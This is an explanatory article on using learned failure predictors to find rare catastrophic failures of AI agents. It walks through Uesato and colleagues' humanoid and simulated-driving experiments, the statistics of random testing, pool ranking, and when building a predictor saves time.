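# Learned failure predictors for finding rare, catastrophic failures of AI agents

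## Why does random testing miss rare failures, and what could a predictor change?

A failure predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely an AI agent is to fail from a given starting point. An agent is any system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a program that drives a car or a language model that uses software tools. Developers usually test an agent by running it many times under ordinary conditions and counting the failures. If failures are very rare, this takes an enormous number of runs, and a tester who can do only a modest number may see none. With a predictor, the tester can score many possible starting points, which takes very little computation, and run the agent only from those that look dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced this method in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018).

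Uesato and colleagues ran one of their two tests on a simulated humanoid that has to stay on its feet. The agent is a neural network that controls the body. At every step it receives the joint angles and velocities and outputs a movement, and in training it earned more reward the higher it kept the head. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. It lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the humanoid falls, meaning that its head drops below 0.7 metres. The researchers counted a fall as a *catastrophic failure*, an outcome so severe that even one occurrence matters. A simulated fall does no damage, but it stands in for something like a car crash. The *initial condition* is whatever the tester can set before the episode starts, here the humanoid's opening pose. The researchers drew the poses from a collection of about 60 million, recorded from another agent's successful runs so that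 each pose gave the humanoid a fair chance.

Training took roughly 275,000 episodes, or eight hours on 32 processors and a GPU. The *training log* records the initial condition and outcome of each episode. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the agent saved during training. Early checkpoints fall often, but the best late ones fall so rarely that their falls are hard to find with ordinary testing.

### The cost of random testing

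Random testing, which many papers call vanilla Monte Carlo, draws initial conditions from their usual distribution and runs the agent from each. If *p* is the failure rate, the probability that such an episode ends in failure, the tester needs 1/*p* episodes on average to find one failure. The chance of seeing no failure in *N* independent episodes is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is very nearly e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small.

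Uesato and colleagues trained five humanoid agents, and the median one fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing took 77 hours of simulation on average to find one fall. Suppose a tester runs this agent for 300,000 episodes, slightly more than it played in training. The chance of seeing no falls, and so concluding that the humanoid never falls, is (1 − 1/110,000)^300,000, or about 6.5 percent. Reducing that chance below 5 percent takes about 330,000 episodes. Most evaluations are much shorter than training, and a tester who stopped at 10,000 episodes would see no falls 91 percent of the time.

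| Episodes run | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 1/*p* | 37% |
| 2/*p* | about 13.5% |
| 3/*p* | 5% |

The last row also applies when testing finds no failures. After *N* episodes without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Showing that the rate is below one in a hundred million therefore takes about 300 million episodes without a failure.

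The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that test fleets would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. To show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would need 275 million miles without a fatal failure, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the report. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so a decade of work by a leading company has covered about the distance needed for one such test. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the driving software changes in a way that could affect safety.

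Simulation is cheaper, but random testing still needs many runs to find each rare failure. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) simulated a car crossing an intersection about 800 million times over three weeks and collected 5,020 failures, about one for every 160,000 runs.

Language models are used so often that even very low failure rates matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may answer safely throughout a small trial yet give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) considers failures by autonomous agents, such as deleting a company's database or making an irreversible payment. If a billion people run such agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure will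 happen many times.

When failures are rare, it is also hard to tell which agent is more reliable. Uesato and colleagues used random testing to look for the most reliable of 50 checkpoints of the humanoid. In that test 36 of the 50 never fell, so it could not rank those 36. To estimate the true failure rates, the researchers ran each checkpoint 160,000 times, which took 231 processor-days, and two checkpoints still had no recorded falls.

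### What an ideal predictor would know

Two things decide whether the humanoid falls. One is the initial condition, *x*, which the tester chooses. The other is everything that the tester can neither set nor observe, such as random noise in the agent's movements or in the simulator. Call this *Z*. The ideal predictor is the function

*f\**(*x*) = the probability, over the randomness in *Z*, that an episode started from *x* ends in failure.

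If a pose has *f\** = 0.25, the humanoid falls in a quarter of the episodes that start from it. The failure rate *p* is the average of *f\** over the normal distribution of poses. For a language-model agent, *x* might be the task and the starting files, and *Z* would include the random draws used to pick each word.

A tester who knew *f\** exactly would run the initial condition with the highest value until the agent failed, since trying other conditions would teach the tester nothing. Let *M* be that highest value. Whatever condition the tester picks for an episode, the chance of a failure is at most *M*, so the chance of having seen none after *N* episodes is at least (1 − *M*)^*N*. Repeating the worst condition achieves this minimum, so no other strategy finds a failure in fewer episodes on average. The expected number is 1/*M*. If the worst pose has *f\** = 0.25, the search takes four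 episodes on average, compared with 110,000 for random testing.

In practice testers have at best an approximation, which I will write *f* where the difference matters.

Repeating the top-scored condition is then risky, because the search will never end if the score is wrong and the agent never fails under that condition.

The larger problem is getting an approximation at all. Running a reliable agent from many initial conditions and recording which runs fail produces almost no failures to train a classifier on. Collecting 100 falls from the median humanoid would take about 11 million episodes, about 40 times as many as its training took. By then, the tester would already know the failure rate quite well and have little need for a predictor. Yang and colleagues note the same circularity for language models, where training a model to recognise the approach of a rare event is itself a rare-event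 problem.

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) write that the problem gets harder as systems improve, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. They report that in the perception tasks that matter most for safety, ordinary examples often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies for imbalanced data handle ratios up to about a thousand to one. The humanoid's ratio of 110,000 to one far exceeds that limit. Uesato and colleagues got around the shortage by learning from weaker checkpoints of the same agent, which fail more often, but this works only if those failures resemble the final agent's.

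### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

Testers may want a predictor for either of two tasks. *Failure search* means finding at least one failure in as few episodes as possible, usually so that developers can study it and repair the agent. *Risk estimation* means measuring the failure rate *p* in as few episodes as possible, to decide whether the agent is safe enough to use. Engineers usually call these tasks falsification and failure probability estimation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) also lists an intermediate task, finding the most likely failure.

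Finding a failure reveals little about how often it occurs. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give the example of an aircraft's terrain warning that sounds too late at one combination of altitude, descent rate and distance from the ground. A test that finds this combination proves the fault exists, but the certification authority still needs to know how often aircraft meet those conditions in service.

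A tester who deliberately picks dangerous conditions cannot estimate the failure rate in normal use by just counting failures. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that the tester has to weight each result by how likely its initial condition was in normal operation. Estimating risk also requires testing a range of conditions. Repeating the single worst pose produces failures most often, but it gives no information about falls from other poses, which may account for most of *p*.

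Random testing takes more episodes to measure a failure rate than to find a single failure. Uesato and colleagues needed about 510,000 random episodes to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence, compared with an average of 110,000 to find one fall.

### Scoring a predictor, and the most it can save

Suppose that a tester has run one episode from each of 1,000 initial conditions, and four ended in failure. The *base rate*, the share of failures in the whole set, is 0.004. A predictor that has not seen the outcomes now ranks the conditions from most to least dangerous, and the four failures turn up at ranks 1, 4, 10 and 40. *Precision* is the share of the selected conditions that really fail. *Recall* is the share of all failures that the selection catches. Both depend on how far down the ranking the tester goes:

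| Conditions selected | Failures caught | Precision | Recall | Episodes per failure | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1 | 250 |
| Top 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 125 |
| Top 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 75 |
| Top 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 | 25 |
| All 1,000 | 4 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 250 | 1 |

The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) summarizes the whole ranking as one number between 0 and 1. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each rank where a new failure appears, which here gives (1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.475. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate, as *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. A score of 0.1 is no better than random if one condition in ten fails,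 but very good if one in ten thousand does.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure when failures are rare. A model that never predicts a failure is correct on 996 of the 1,000 conditions. The predictor above is correct on only 992 if it flags its top ten, even though it catches three of the four failures. Saito and Rehmsmeier show the same weakness with two sets of 20 cases. Accuracy is 0.6 on both, but precision is 0.6 on the set with ten positive cases and 0.33 on the set with five.

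The last column of the table shows the *saving factor*, which is the number of episodes random testing needs per failure found, divided by the number the guided method needs. Random testing needs 1/*p* episodes, where *p* is the base rate of failure. A guided method needs 1/*π*, where *π* is its precision, the fraction of its selected conditions that fail. The saving factor is therefore *π*/*p*. Precision cannot exceed 1, so the saving factor in failure search cannot exceed 1/*p*, however good the predictor. This ceiling is 110,000 for the humanoid and 1,000 for an agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes. A large saving factor may therefore result as much from the rarity of failures as from the quality of the predictor, so comparing factors from two experiments requires knowing both failure rates.

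Chance can lower the ceiling further, because even the ideal tester needs 1/*M* episodes per failure, where *M* is the highest value of *f\**. The true limit is therefore *M*/*p*. If every pose carried the same tiny risk of the humanoid falling, *M* would equal *p* and a perfect predictor would save no episodes. Prediction helps when failures cluster in particular initial conditions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) studied one such system, a car that must brake behind another. Its collisions came from a small region of starting distances and speeds, close to the edge of what a simplified model had marked as safe.

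## How is a predictor learned from agents that fail more often?

Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on the training log, which records the many falls of the humanoid's earlier checkpoints. They called the method a *continuation approach*, after a technique in numerical mathematics that starts with an easy version of a problem and moves gradually to the hard one. The easy version here is predicting the failures of an agent that fails often. Collecting the data requires no extra episodes, because developers already run these episodes to train the agent.

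The second test of the method used a simulated car that drives around a track. The initial condition is the shape of the track, described by twelve numbers, and any collision with a wall counts as a failure. Training on tracks with sharper turns than those in the final test made the car's failure rate about 20 times lower. A predictor can still learn from the training log because it estimates the risk of each track separately. The different mix of tracks changes only which kinds of track it has the most evidence about.

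### What the predictor learns from

Each record in the log contains the initial condition, a short description of the agent at the time, and the outcome. The description is necessary because the agent keeps changing, so a pose that made the humanoid fall early in training may be harmless later.

Uesato and colleagues described the agent with two numbers, training progress and noise. Training progress is the current training step divided by the total number of steps. Many copies of the humanoid played at once during training, and most made random changes to their movements so that the agent would discover new ones. Noise is the standard deviation of these changes, which ranged from 0 to 0.4, divided by its maximum. The invented records below show the format.

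| Record | Initial condition | Training progress | Noise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged episode | Pose A | 0.35 | 1.00 | Fell |
| Logged episode | Pose B | 0.60 | 0.25 | Stayed up |
| Logged episode | Pose C | 0.95 | 0 | Stayed up |
| Query | Pose D | 1.00 | 0 | ? |

Recording the noise helps the predictor separate falls caused by the pose from falls caused by the random movements. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) gives two reasons why a predictor only approximates the true risk. One is this randomness, and the other is that the log may be too small or too uniform to represent all the conditions the agent will meet.

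The researchers left out the start of training, when the agent failed very frequently. They kept the last 200,000 of roughly 275,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for driving. An agent that falls from nearly every pose provides little evidence about which poses are especially dangerous.

They then trained a classifier, a model that takes the condition and the two numbers and outputs an estimate *f* between 0 and 1. Training reduces the *cross-entropy loss*, which is −log *f* for an episode that ended in failure and −log(1 − *f*) for one that did not. If a fraction *q* of similar episodes failed, the average loss is

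−*q* log *f* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *f*),

which is smallest when *f* = *q*. The classifier therefore learns to output probabilities, although every example it receives is a plain pass or failure.

The tester gives the predictor a new initial condition and a description of the agent under test, which is progress 1 and noise 0 for a fully trained agent without noise. The humanoid's reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the researchers searched for failures in the checkpoint that seemed most reliable, which was not always the last.

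### The two classifiers

For driving, Uesato and colleagues used an ordinary four-layer neural network with 32 units per hidden layer. A sigmoid function converts its output to a probability of failure. The network has only a few thousand weights, so predicting failure on a track takes far less computation than running the agent on it.

The humanoid's log contained few falls by reliable versions of the agent. To make better use of them, the researchers chose a model that compares each new case directly with logged episodes. It is a simplified form of an earlier design, the differentiable neural dictionary. A one-layer network first turns each episode, meaning the pose and the description of the agent, into a point in a 16-dimensional space. The model does the same with the new case and finds the 32 nearest logged episodes. A neighbour at distance *d* receives the weight

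*w* = exp(−*d*²/2),

so an identical case has weight 1 and a distant one has a weight close to 0. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would give distant neighbours the most weight.) The predicted risk is

*f* = (*b* + sum of the weights of neighbours that failed) / (2*b* + sum of all the weights).

Without *b*, the formula would give the weighted share of neighbours that failed. *b* is a *pseudocount*, which has the same effect as adding two imaginary neighbours of weight *b*, one that failed and one that passed. The model learns the value of *b* during training. The table shows the results for *b* = 0.1.

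| Distance to the 32 neighbours | Weight of each | Falls among them | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 3.7 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 3.7 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Very large | Almost 0 | Any number | 0.5 |

The pseudocount hardly matters close to the data. As a pose gets further from the data, all the weights shrink towards 0 and the prediction approaches *b*/(2*b*), or one half, which is far too high for an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes. An unfamiliar pose therefore scores higher than a familiar pose where an eighth of similar episodes ended in a fall.

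This makes the tester try poses for which the log provides no evidence of safety. Doing so could waste many episodes if such poses were common and the agent handled them well. They should be uncommon here, because the training and test poses came from the same collection.

The researchers chose the number of layers in the driving predictor and the number of neighbours in the humanoid predictor by checking predictions on part of the log held out from training. They did not tune either predictor on the results of the failure search, because a tester in practice would not have those results yet.

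### Why weaker agents can reveal where a stronger one fails

Weaker agents are informative if some conditions are dangerous for every agent. In the simplest case, the risk is the product of two factors:

*f\**(*x*, agent) = *g*(*x*) · *h*(agent).

Here *g* measures how dangerous an initial condition is, regardless of the agent, and *h* measures how prone an agent is to failure, regardless of the condition. Better training lowers *h* but does not change *g*.

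Suppose that 1 percent of tracks have sharp turns and the rest are ordinary. An early agent and the final agent crash at these rates:

| | Early agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on sharp tracks | 20% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate on ordinary tracks | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Failure rate on all tracks | 0.398% | 0.00995% |
| Random episodes per failure | About 250 | About 10,000 |
| Random episodes for 100 failures | About 25,000 | About 1,000,000 |

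Both agents are 100 times as likely to crash on sharp tracks as on ordinary ones, and *g* describes this difference between tracks. On either kind of track, the early agent is 40 times as likely to crash as the final one, and *h* describes this difference between agents.

In 25,000 episodes the early agent meets about 250 sharp tracks and crashes on 50 of them. It also crashes about 50 times on the 24,750 ordinary tracks. A failure rate estimated from 50 failures has a statistical error of about 14 percent, so a classifier can easily learn that sharp tracks are far more dangerous. The final agent would crash only two or three times in the same number of episodes, which is too few to learn much from, so learning *g* takes fewer episodes with weaker agents.

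Once the tester knows that sharp tracks are the dangerous ones, they can run the final agent only on those. The expected number of episodes needed to find a failure then drops from about 10,000 to 1/0.005 = 200, a reduction of about 50 times. This is smaller than the 100-fold difference in risk between sharp tracks and other tracks because sharp tracks already account for half of the final agent's failures in random testing.

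The tester may know much less about *h*, since the log contains few failures by agents as good as the final one. Suppose the final agent is 40 times safer than the early one, but the predictor treats it as only 10 times safer. Its estimates are then 2 percent for sharp tracks and 0.02 percent for ordinary ones, both four times too high. It still ranks the sharp tracks first, so the search still takes 200 episodes. An error in *g* is more serious. If the predictor ranked ordinary tracks above sharp ones, the search would take 20,000 episodes, twice as many as random testing.

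For failure search, then, the shape of the predictor, meaning how risk varies from one condition to another, matters more than its overall magnitude.

If the product formula held exactly, the predictor would not need a description of the agent. The average risk of a condition over all the versions in the log would be *g*(*x*) times the average of *h*, which ranks the conditions in the same order as *g*(*x*) does. Indago, Biagiola and Tonella's tool for testing agents, uses no such description and learns only from pairs of initial condition and outcome.

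Indago also gives failures extra weight in the loss, because passes greatly outnumber them. This raises the predicted probabilities but keeps their order. If each failure counts *w* times as much as a pass, the best output for a true risk *q* becomes *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*), which still rises with *q*. With *w* = 99, a true risk of 1 percent produces a score of 0.5.

The product formula cannot hold for very weak agents, because no probability can exceed 1. If an agent crashes on 98 percent of ordinary tracks, sharp tracks can raise its crash rate by at most 2 percentage points, not multiply it by 100, and such a small difference is hard to measure. The most useful agents for training a predictor fail often enough to provide examples but pass under most conditions.

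### Choosing which conditions to run

To avoid getting stuck on one wrongly scored condition, Uesato and colleagues used a simple procedure, *pool ranking*:

1. Draw *n* initial conditions at random from their normal distribution.
2. Score each of them with the predictor.
3. Run the agent once from the condition with the highest score.
4. Stop if the agent fails. Otherwise, return to step 1 and draw a new pool.

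Biagiola and Tonella call this the sampling approach, and they compare it with hill climbing and genetic search, which modify conditions to raise their scores.

The tester sets the pool size *n* according to how much they trust the predictor. If *n* is 1, the scores have no effect and the procedure is random testing. As *n* grows, the agent runs from conditions with increasingly extreme scores. That helps if the predictor is right about the extremes, but it also makes the procedure more likely to select any condition that the predictor badly overrates.

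The driving example can show both effects. In the first case, the predictor ranks every sharp track above every ordinary one. In the second, it does the same but wrongly scores oddly shaped tracks, which make up one in 10,000, above all others, although the final agent never crashes on them. The table gives the expected number of episodes to find one failure.

| Pool size *n* | Correct predictor | Flawed predictor |
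|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,050 | 10,050 |
| 10 | 1,910 | 1,910 |
| 100 | 314 | 317 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 221 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 544 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 4.4 million |

A pool of 100 contains a sharp track 63 percent of the time, and a pool of 1,000 almost always contains one. Larger pools don't help further in this example, because the predictor gives all sharp tracks the same score. With the flawed predictor, nearly every pool of 100,000 contains an odd track, so the agent spends nearly all its episodes on tracks where it cannot crash. With a pool of 1,000, the same flaw increases the number of episodes needed to find a crash by only about 10 percent.

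Uesato and colleagues used pools of 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. They did not tune these sizes, because a tester who wants to find one failure on a fixed budget cannot try several settings first. Afterwards they checked pools ten times smaller and ten times larger. For the humanoid, finding a fall took a median of 173 episodes with pools of 1,000, 33 with pools of 10,000 and 11 with pools of 100,000. Driving showed the same trend. The predictors' highest scores were therefore accurate enough that the researchers could have relied on them more by using larger pools, though a tester could not have known this in advance.

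### Why older methods need more than a pass or a failure

Engineers already had ways to find rare failures without a weaker version of the system. One is the *cross-entropy method*, which is different from cross-entropy loss. It needs a graded score of how close each run came to failure. In tests of aircraft collision avoidance, the score could be the smallest distance between two aircraft. The tester simulates 1,000 encounters, keeps the 100 closest, and adjusts the sampling distribution to make similar encounters more likely. The next 1,000 encounters are generally closer, and the tester repeats the process until collisions appear. According to Corso and colleagues, testers usually keep between 1 and 20 percent of the runs in each round.

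*Multilevel splitting*, which dates from 1951 and is closely related to what engineers call subset simulation, also uses a series of thresholds. The method expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones, each of which can be measured with a moderate number of runs. If a collision happens once in 100,000 encounters, the tester might choose five distances, each smaller than the last, so that a tenth of the runs that get within one distance also get within the next. Multiplying the five probabilities of 0.1 gives 0.00001.

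The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting don't work if the only outcomes are pass and failure. In 1,000 episodes, the median humanoid has less than a 1 percent chance of falling even once. If it never falls, every episode has the same score, so the cross-entropy method has no best 10 percent to keep and no direction in which to adjust the sampling. Multilevel splitting has no threshold to use between a pass and a failure. Uesato and colleagues liken training a classifier on the final agent alone to a single round of the cross-entropy method, which would have no failures to learn from.

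If the log contains too few failures, Indago can learn from a graded score, which a tester can sometimes construct. Corso and colleagues found that most tests of cars and aircraft use some measure of distance from an accident. The score has to worsen as failure approaches. For the humanoid, it could be the lowest height its head reached in an episode, but that would not help if the humanoid stood equally steadily from almost every pose and collapsed from a few.

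The continuation approach of Uesato and colleagues keeps the definition of failure fixed and uses weaker agents from earlier in training. The agents' failure rates fall step by step as training goes on, providing a progression from common to rare failures. Multilevel splitting creates a similar progression by loosening the definition of failure while keeping the system the same. Corso and colleagues consider the continuation approach well suited to systems that learn, since their earlier versions fail more easily but in related ways.

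### What must carry over to the final agent

"Related ways" has to mean something fairly specific for the method to work. The order of the initial conditions by risk must carry over from the weaker agents to the final one, while the level of risk need not. If the weaker agents fail more often from *x*₁ than from *x*₂, the final agent must not fail less often from *x*₁ than from *x*₂. Equivalently, there must be some function *φ* that never decreases, such that

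*f\**(*x*, final agent) = *φ*(*f\**(*x*, weaker agent)).

The product formula is the special case in which *φ* multiplies every risk by the same constant, 1/40 in the driving example. Other functions also keep the risks in the same order. If *φ* squared each risk, the final agent would crash on 4 percent of sharp tracks and 0.0004 percent of ordinary ones. The ratio between the two rates would rise from 100 to 10,000, but the early agent's crashes would still show which tracks are riskier for the final agent.

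Because only the order matters, the method can work even if almost none of the logged failures would happen again with the final agent. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the final agent may pass a condition logged as a failure, because the agent improved later in training. The logged failure is then a *stale label*. In the driving example, running the final agent once on each of the 100 tracks where the early agent crashed would produce an average of only about 0.25 crashes in total. Nearly all the labels are stale, but they correctly show that sharp tracks are dangerous, and a predictor trained on them makes the search 50 times more efficient.

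The order does not have to be perfect. Biagiola and Tonella argue that a search needs only a useful direction, and mistakes among low-risk conditions do no harm, because pool ranking never runs them. But preserving the order gives a large saving only if the conditions that the predictor scores highest are also much riskier than average for the final agent.

The requirement is somewhat weaker if the predictor also receives a description of the agent. The classifiers of Uesato and colleagues take training progress as an input and do not have to follow the product formula, so they can learn, for example, that left turns become safe halfway through training while right turns stay dangerous. The order of risk can then change during training, provided that the change appears in the log and the trend continues up to the agent under test.

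A description cannot help the predictor detect a kind of failure that appears only in the final agent. If every weaker version handled a certain kind of track safely, the predictor will give those tracks low scores, even if the final agent often crashes on them. Pool ranking will then select those tracks less often than random testing would.

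## How many test runs did the first predictors save?

Uesato and colleagues compared pool ranking with random testing on ten trained agents, five that drove a car and five that kept the humanoid standing. For the median humanoid agent, pool ranking took 33 episodes on average to find a fall, while random testing took 110,000.

### The two tests

The driving agents raced alone in TORCS, a 3D car racing game. At each step the agent received 15 numbers describing its position, its velocity and the nearby shape of the track, and it earned more reward for moving faster along the centre line. Hitting a wall counted as a failure and ended the episode with a large penalty. The twelve numbers that define a track give the positions and curvatures of its waypoints. The researchers drew these numbers at random and rejected tracks that crossed themselves. An episode lasted at most 3,600 steps, and each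 agent trained for about 270,000 episodes.

The humanoid has 21 joints and runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo. As before, it fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres.

The researchers wanted agents that seldom failed, so they made both kinds more reliable. The finished driving agent always took its most probable action instead of drawing one at random, which roughly halved its crashes. They added 1,000 demonstrations by another agent to the humanoid's training data, which cut its falls to about a quarter.

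They then ran each agent for 5 million random episodes and 20,000 guided ones. The table gives the lowest, median and highest results among the five agents.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes per failure | 200 / 1,000 / 2,700 | 60,000 / 110,000 / 180,000 |
| Guided episodes per failure | 3 / 5 / 11 | 19 / 33 / 56 |
| Saving factor | 65 / 198 / 250 | 2,100 / 3,100 / 3,800 |

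The researchers calculated the saving factor separately for each agent, so its median differs slightly from the ratio of the medians above it. The averages are based on many failures. The median humanoid falls about 45 times in five million random episodes, which gives an error of about 15 percent, and about 600 times in 20,000 guided episodes.

A single search can take a little longer than the average. A tester has a 95 percent chance of seeing the median humanoid fall within about 100 guided episodes, compared with about 330,000 random ones. Replaying the failures in the log took a median of 10,000 episodes for the humanoid and never produced a crash in driving, so the log alone did not provide this advantage.

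### Why the humanoid's saving factor is larger

About one guided driving episode in five ends in a crash, a precision of 20 percent. For the humanoid, precision is 3 percent, or one fall in 33 episodes. The humanoid's saving factor is still about 16 times larger, because its failures are 110 times rarer. The saving factor cannot exceed 1/*p*, which is only 1,000 for the median car, so driving could not have matched the humanoid.

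The humanoid's lower precision does not mean that its predictor was worse, because pool size also limits precision. A guided run can fail only if its pool contains a condition from which the agent would fail. The precision therefore cannot exceed

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

where *n* is the pool size. For the median humanoid and a pool of 10,000 this is 8.7 percent, so the saving factor cannot exceed about 9,600.

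The next table compares this limit with the median results for the three pool sizes that Uesato and colleagues tried. The saving factors are ratios of medians.

| Agent | Pool size | Guided episodes per failure | Saving factor | Upper limit | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 | 23 | 43 | 95 | 45% |
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 630 | 32% |
| Car | 10,000 | 3 | 330 | 1,000 | 33% |
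| Humanoid | 1,000 | 173 | 640 | 1,000 | 64% |
| Humanoid | 10,000 | 33 | 3,300 | 9,600 | 35% |
| Humanoid | 100,000 | 11 | 10,000 | 66,000 | 15% |

With pools of 1,000, the humanoid predictor achieved nearly two-thirds of the possible saving and the driving predictor about a third, even though the humanoid predictor had lower precision.

All ten agents failed sooner with the largest pools. But the humanoid's share of the limit fell, which suggests that its predictor was better at telling dangerous poses from ordinary ones than at ranking the most dangerous ones. Chance may also explain part of the shortfall, if the humanoid sometimes stays upright even from its worst poses.

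### Savings in time

The saving in time was much smaller. Random testing took 77 hours to find one fall. Guided testing took 6 minutes, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was 61 times faster rather than 3,100 times. Uesato and colleagues needed only 4.5 minutes to train the driving predictor.

| Time to find one humanoid fall | Random testing | Guided testing |
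|---|---|---|
| Running episodes | 77 hours | about 1.4 minutes |
| Choosing poses | none | about 4.6 minutes |
| Training the predictor | none | 70 minutes |
| Total | 77 hours | 76 minutes |

The split of the 6 minutes in the table is an estimate. An episode takes about 2.5 seconds, so 33 of them take 1.4 minutes. The rest was probably spent scoring about 330,000 poses, which the predictor has to compare with the logged episodes. Scoring one pose takes little time, but scoring this many can take longer than running the agent.

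DeepMind (2019) wrote in a summary of the work that failures that would have taken days to find could be detected in minutes, but this is true only once the predictor has been trained. The training time is somewhat uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives 50 minutes instead of 70, which would raise the saving to about 82-fold.

The comparison also depends on how many processors the tester has. At 2.5 seconds an episode, 110,000 episodes take 77 hours on one processor. On the 32 processors that the developers used for training, random testing would find a fall in about 2.4 hours, only twice as long as the guided search takes. The guided search would still use far less computing in total.

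### Costs and choices outside the count

The saving factors don't count the episodes needed to create the training log. This is reasonable for developers, but an outside tester may not have the log, and running 200,000 episodes to create one would take longer than finding a fall by random testing. Smaller logs may be enough in some cases. Biagiola and Tonella trained predictors after runs of about 7,000 to 11,000 episodes, but pool ranking then found only 1 to 13 failures in 100 tests, compared with about one for random testing.

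New initial conditions also took almost no effort to produce in these experiments. A track is twelve numbers. The humanoid's poses came from 100,000 recorded episodes of another agent, and the count leaves out the work of recording them. A guided search that considers 330,000 candidates to find one failure would be impractical if a person had to write each test or set up each scene.

The choice of humanoid checkpoints affects the results too. Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to help pick the most reliable checkpoint of each agent, and they did not count the episodes this took as part of the failure search. In the training run they examined most closely, the last checkpoint fell once in 50,000 episodes, while the one they picked using the predictor typically fell once in 100,000. If the predictor had been equally precise on the last checkpoint, the saving factor would have been about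 1,500. The selection may also have made the predictor's task harder, since it favoured checkpoints that stayed upright from poses with high predicted risk.

Both tests used simulations, and a short list of numbers could describe each initial condition. The results show that savings of this size are possible, but ten agents in two settings give little idea of how common they are. With the same predictors and agents, the saving was smaller for risk estimation, about 34-fold for the humanoid.

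### When does building a predictor pay?

Let *T* be the time needed to train the predictor, *c* the time to run one episode and *s* the time to choose the condition for one guided episode. Random testing takes *c*/*p* on average to find a failure. Guided testing with precision *π* takes *T* + (*c* + *s*)/*π*. Building a predictor to find one failure therefore saves time when

*c*/*p* > *T* + (*c* + *s*)/*π*.

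For the humanoid, *T* is 4,200 seconds, *c* is 2.5 seconds and the last term is 360 seconds, so the two sides are equal when 1/*p* is about 1,800. If the humanoid fell more often than once in 1,800 episodes, random testing would find a fall before the guided search did.

When the guided search is short, the predictor saves time if random testing would need more episodes to find a failure than the tester could run in the time it takes to train the predictor, or roughly 1/*p* > *T*/*c*. If the tester must first run *L* episodes to create a log, the condition becomes 1/*p* > *L* + *T*/*c*. With *L* at 200,000, a predictor would save time only if the humanoid fell less than once in about 202,000 episodes.

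Simulators have become much faster since 2018, which makes random testing more competitive. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports about 106,000 steps per second on one GPU while training the G1 humanoid robot to walk. At that speed, 110,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take about 17 minutes, compared with the 70 minutes needed to train the 2018 predictor. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 730,000 steps per second on a consumer GPU, which would cut the time to two and a half minutes. Newer hardware should also shorten predictor training, but slow simulation is no longer a reason to build a predictor for this task.

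More detailed simulations can still be slow. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) simulates a single humanoid doing household tasks at 360 to 550 steps per second, or 210 to 278 when it also renders images from three cameras. Xu and colleagues note that one test of a driving or robotic agent can take tens of seconds.

Language-model agents can take even longer. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) estimates that, for agents that repair computer networks, resuming 114,520 episodes from recorded points would take 6,000 GPU-hours, or about three minutes of GPU time per episode.

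The table applies the rule 1/*p* > *T*/*c* to these speeds, assuming the log already exists and the predictor takes 70 minutes to train.

| Agent and simulator | Time per episode | A predictor pays if failures are rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 2018 | 2.5 seconds | 1 in 1,700 |
| Walking robot on a GPU, *MuJoCo Playground* | 0.009 seconds | 1 in 450,000 |
| Fastest humanoid simulation, *LocoMuJoCo* | 0.0014 seconds | 1 in 3.1 million |
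| Household humanoid without cameras, *BiGym 2.0* | 1.8 to 2.8 seconds | 1 in 1,500 to 2,300 |
| Household humanoid with cameras, *BiGym 2.0* | 3.6 to 4.8 seconds | 1 in 900 to 1,200 |
| Language-model agent repairing a network | 3 minutes | 1 in 22 |

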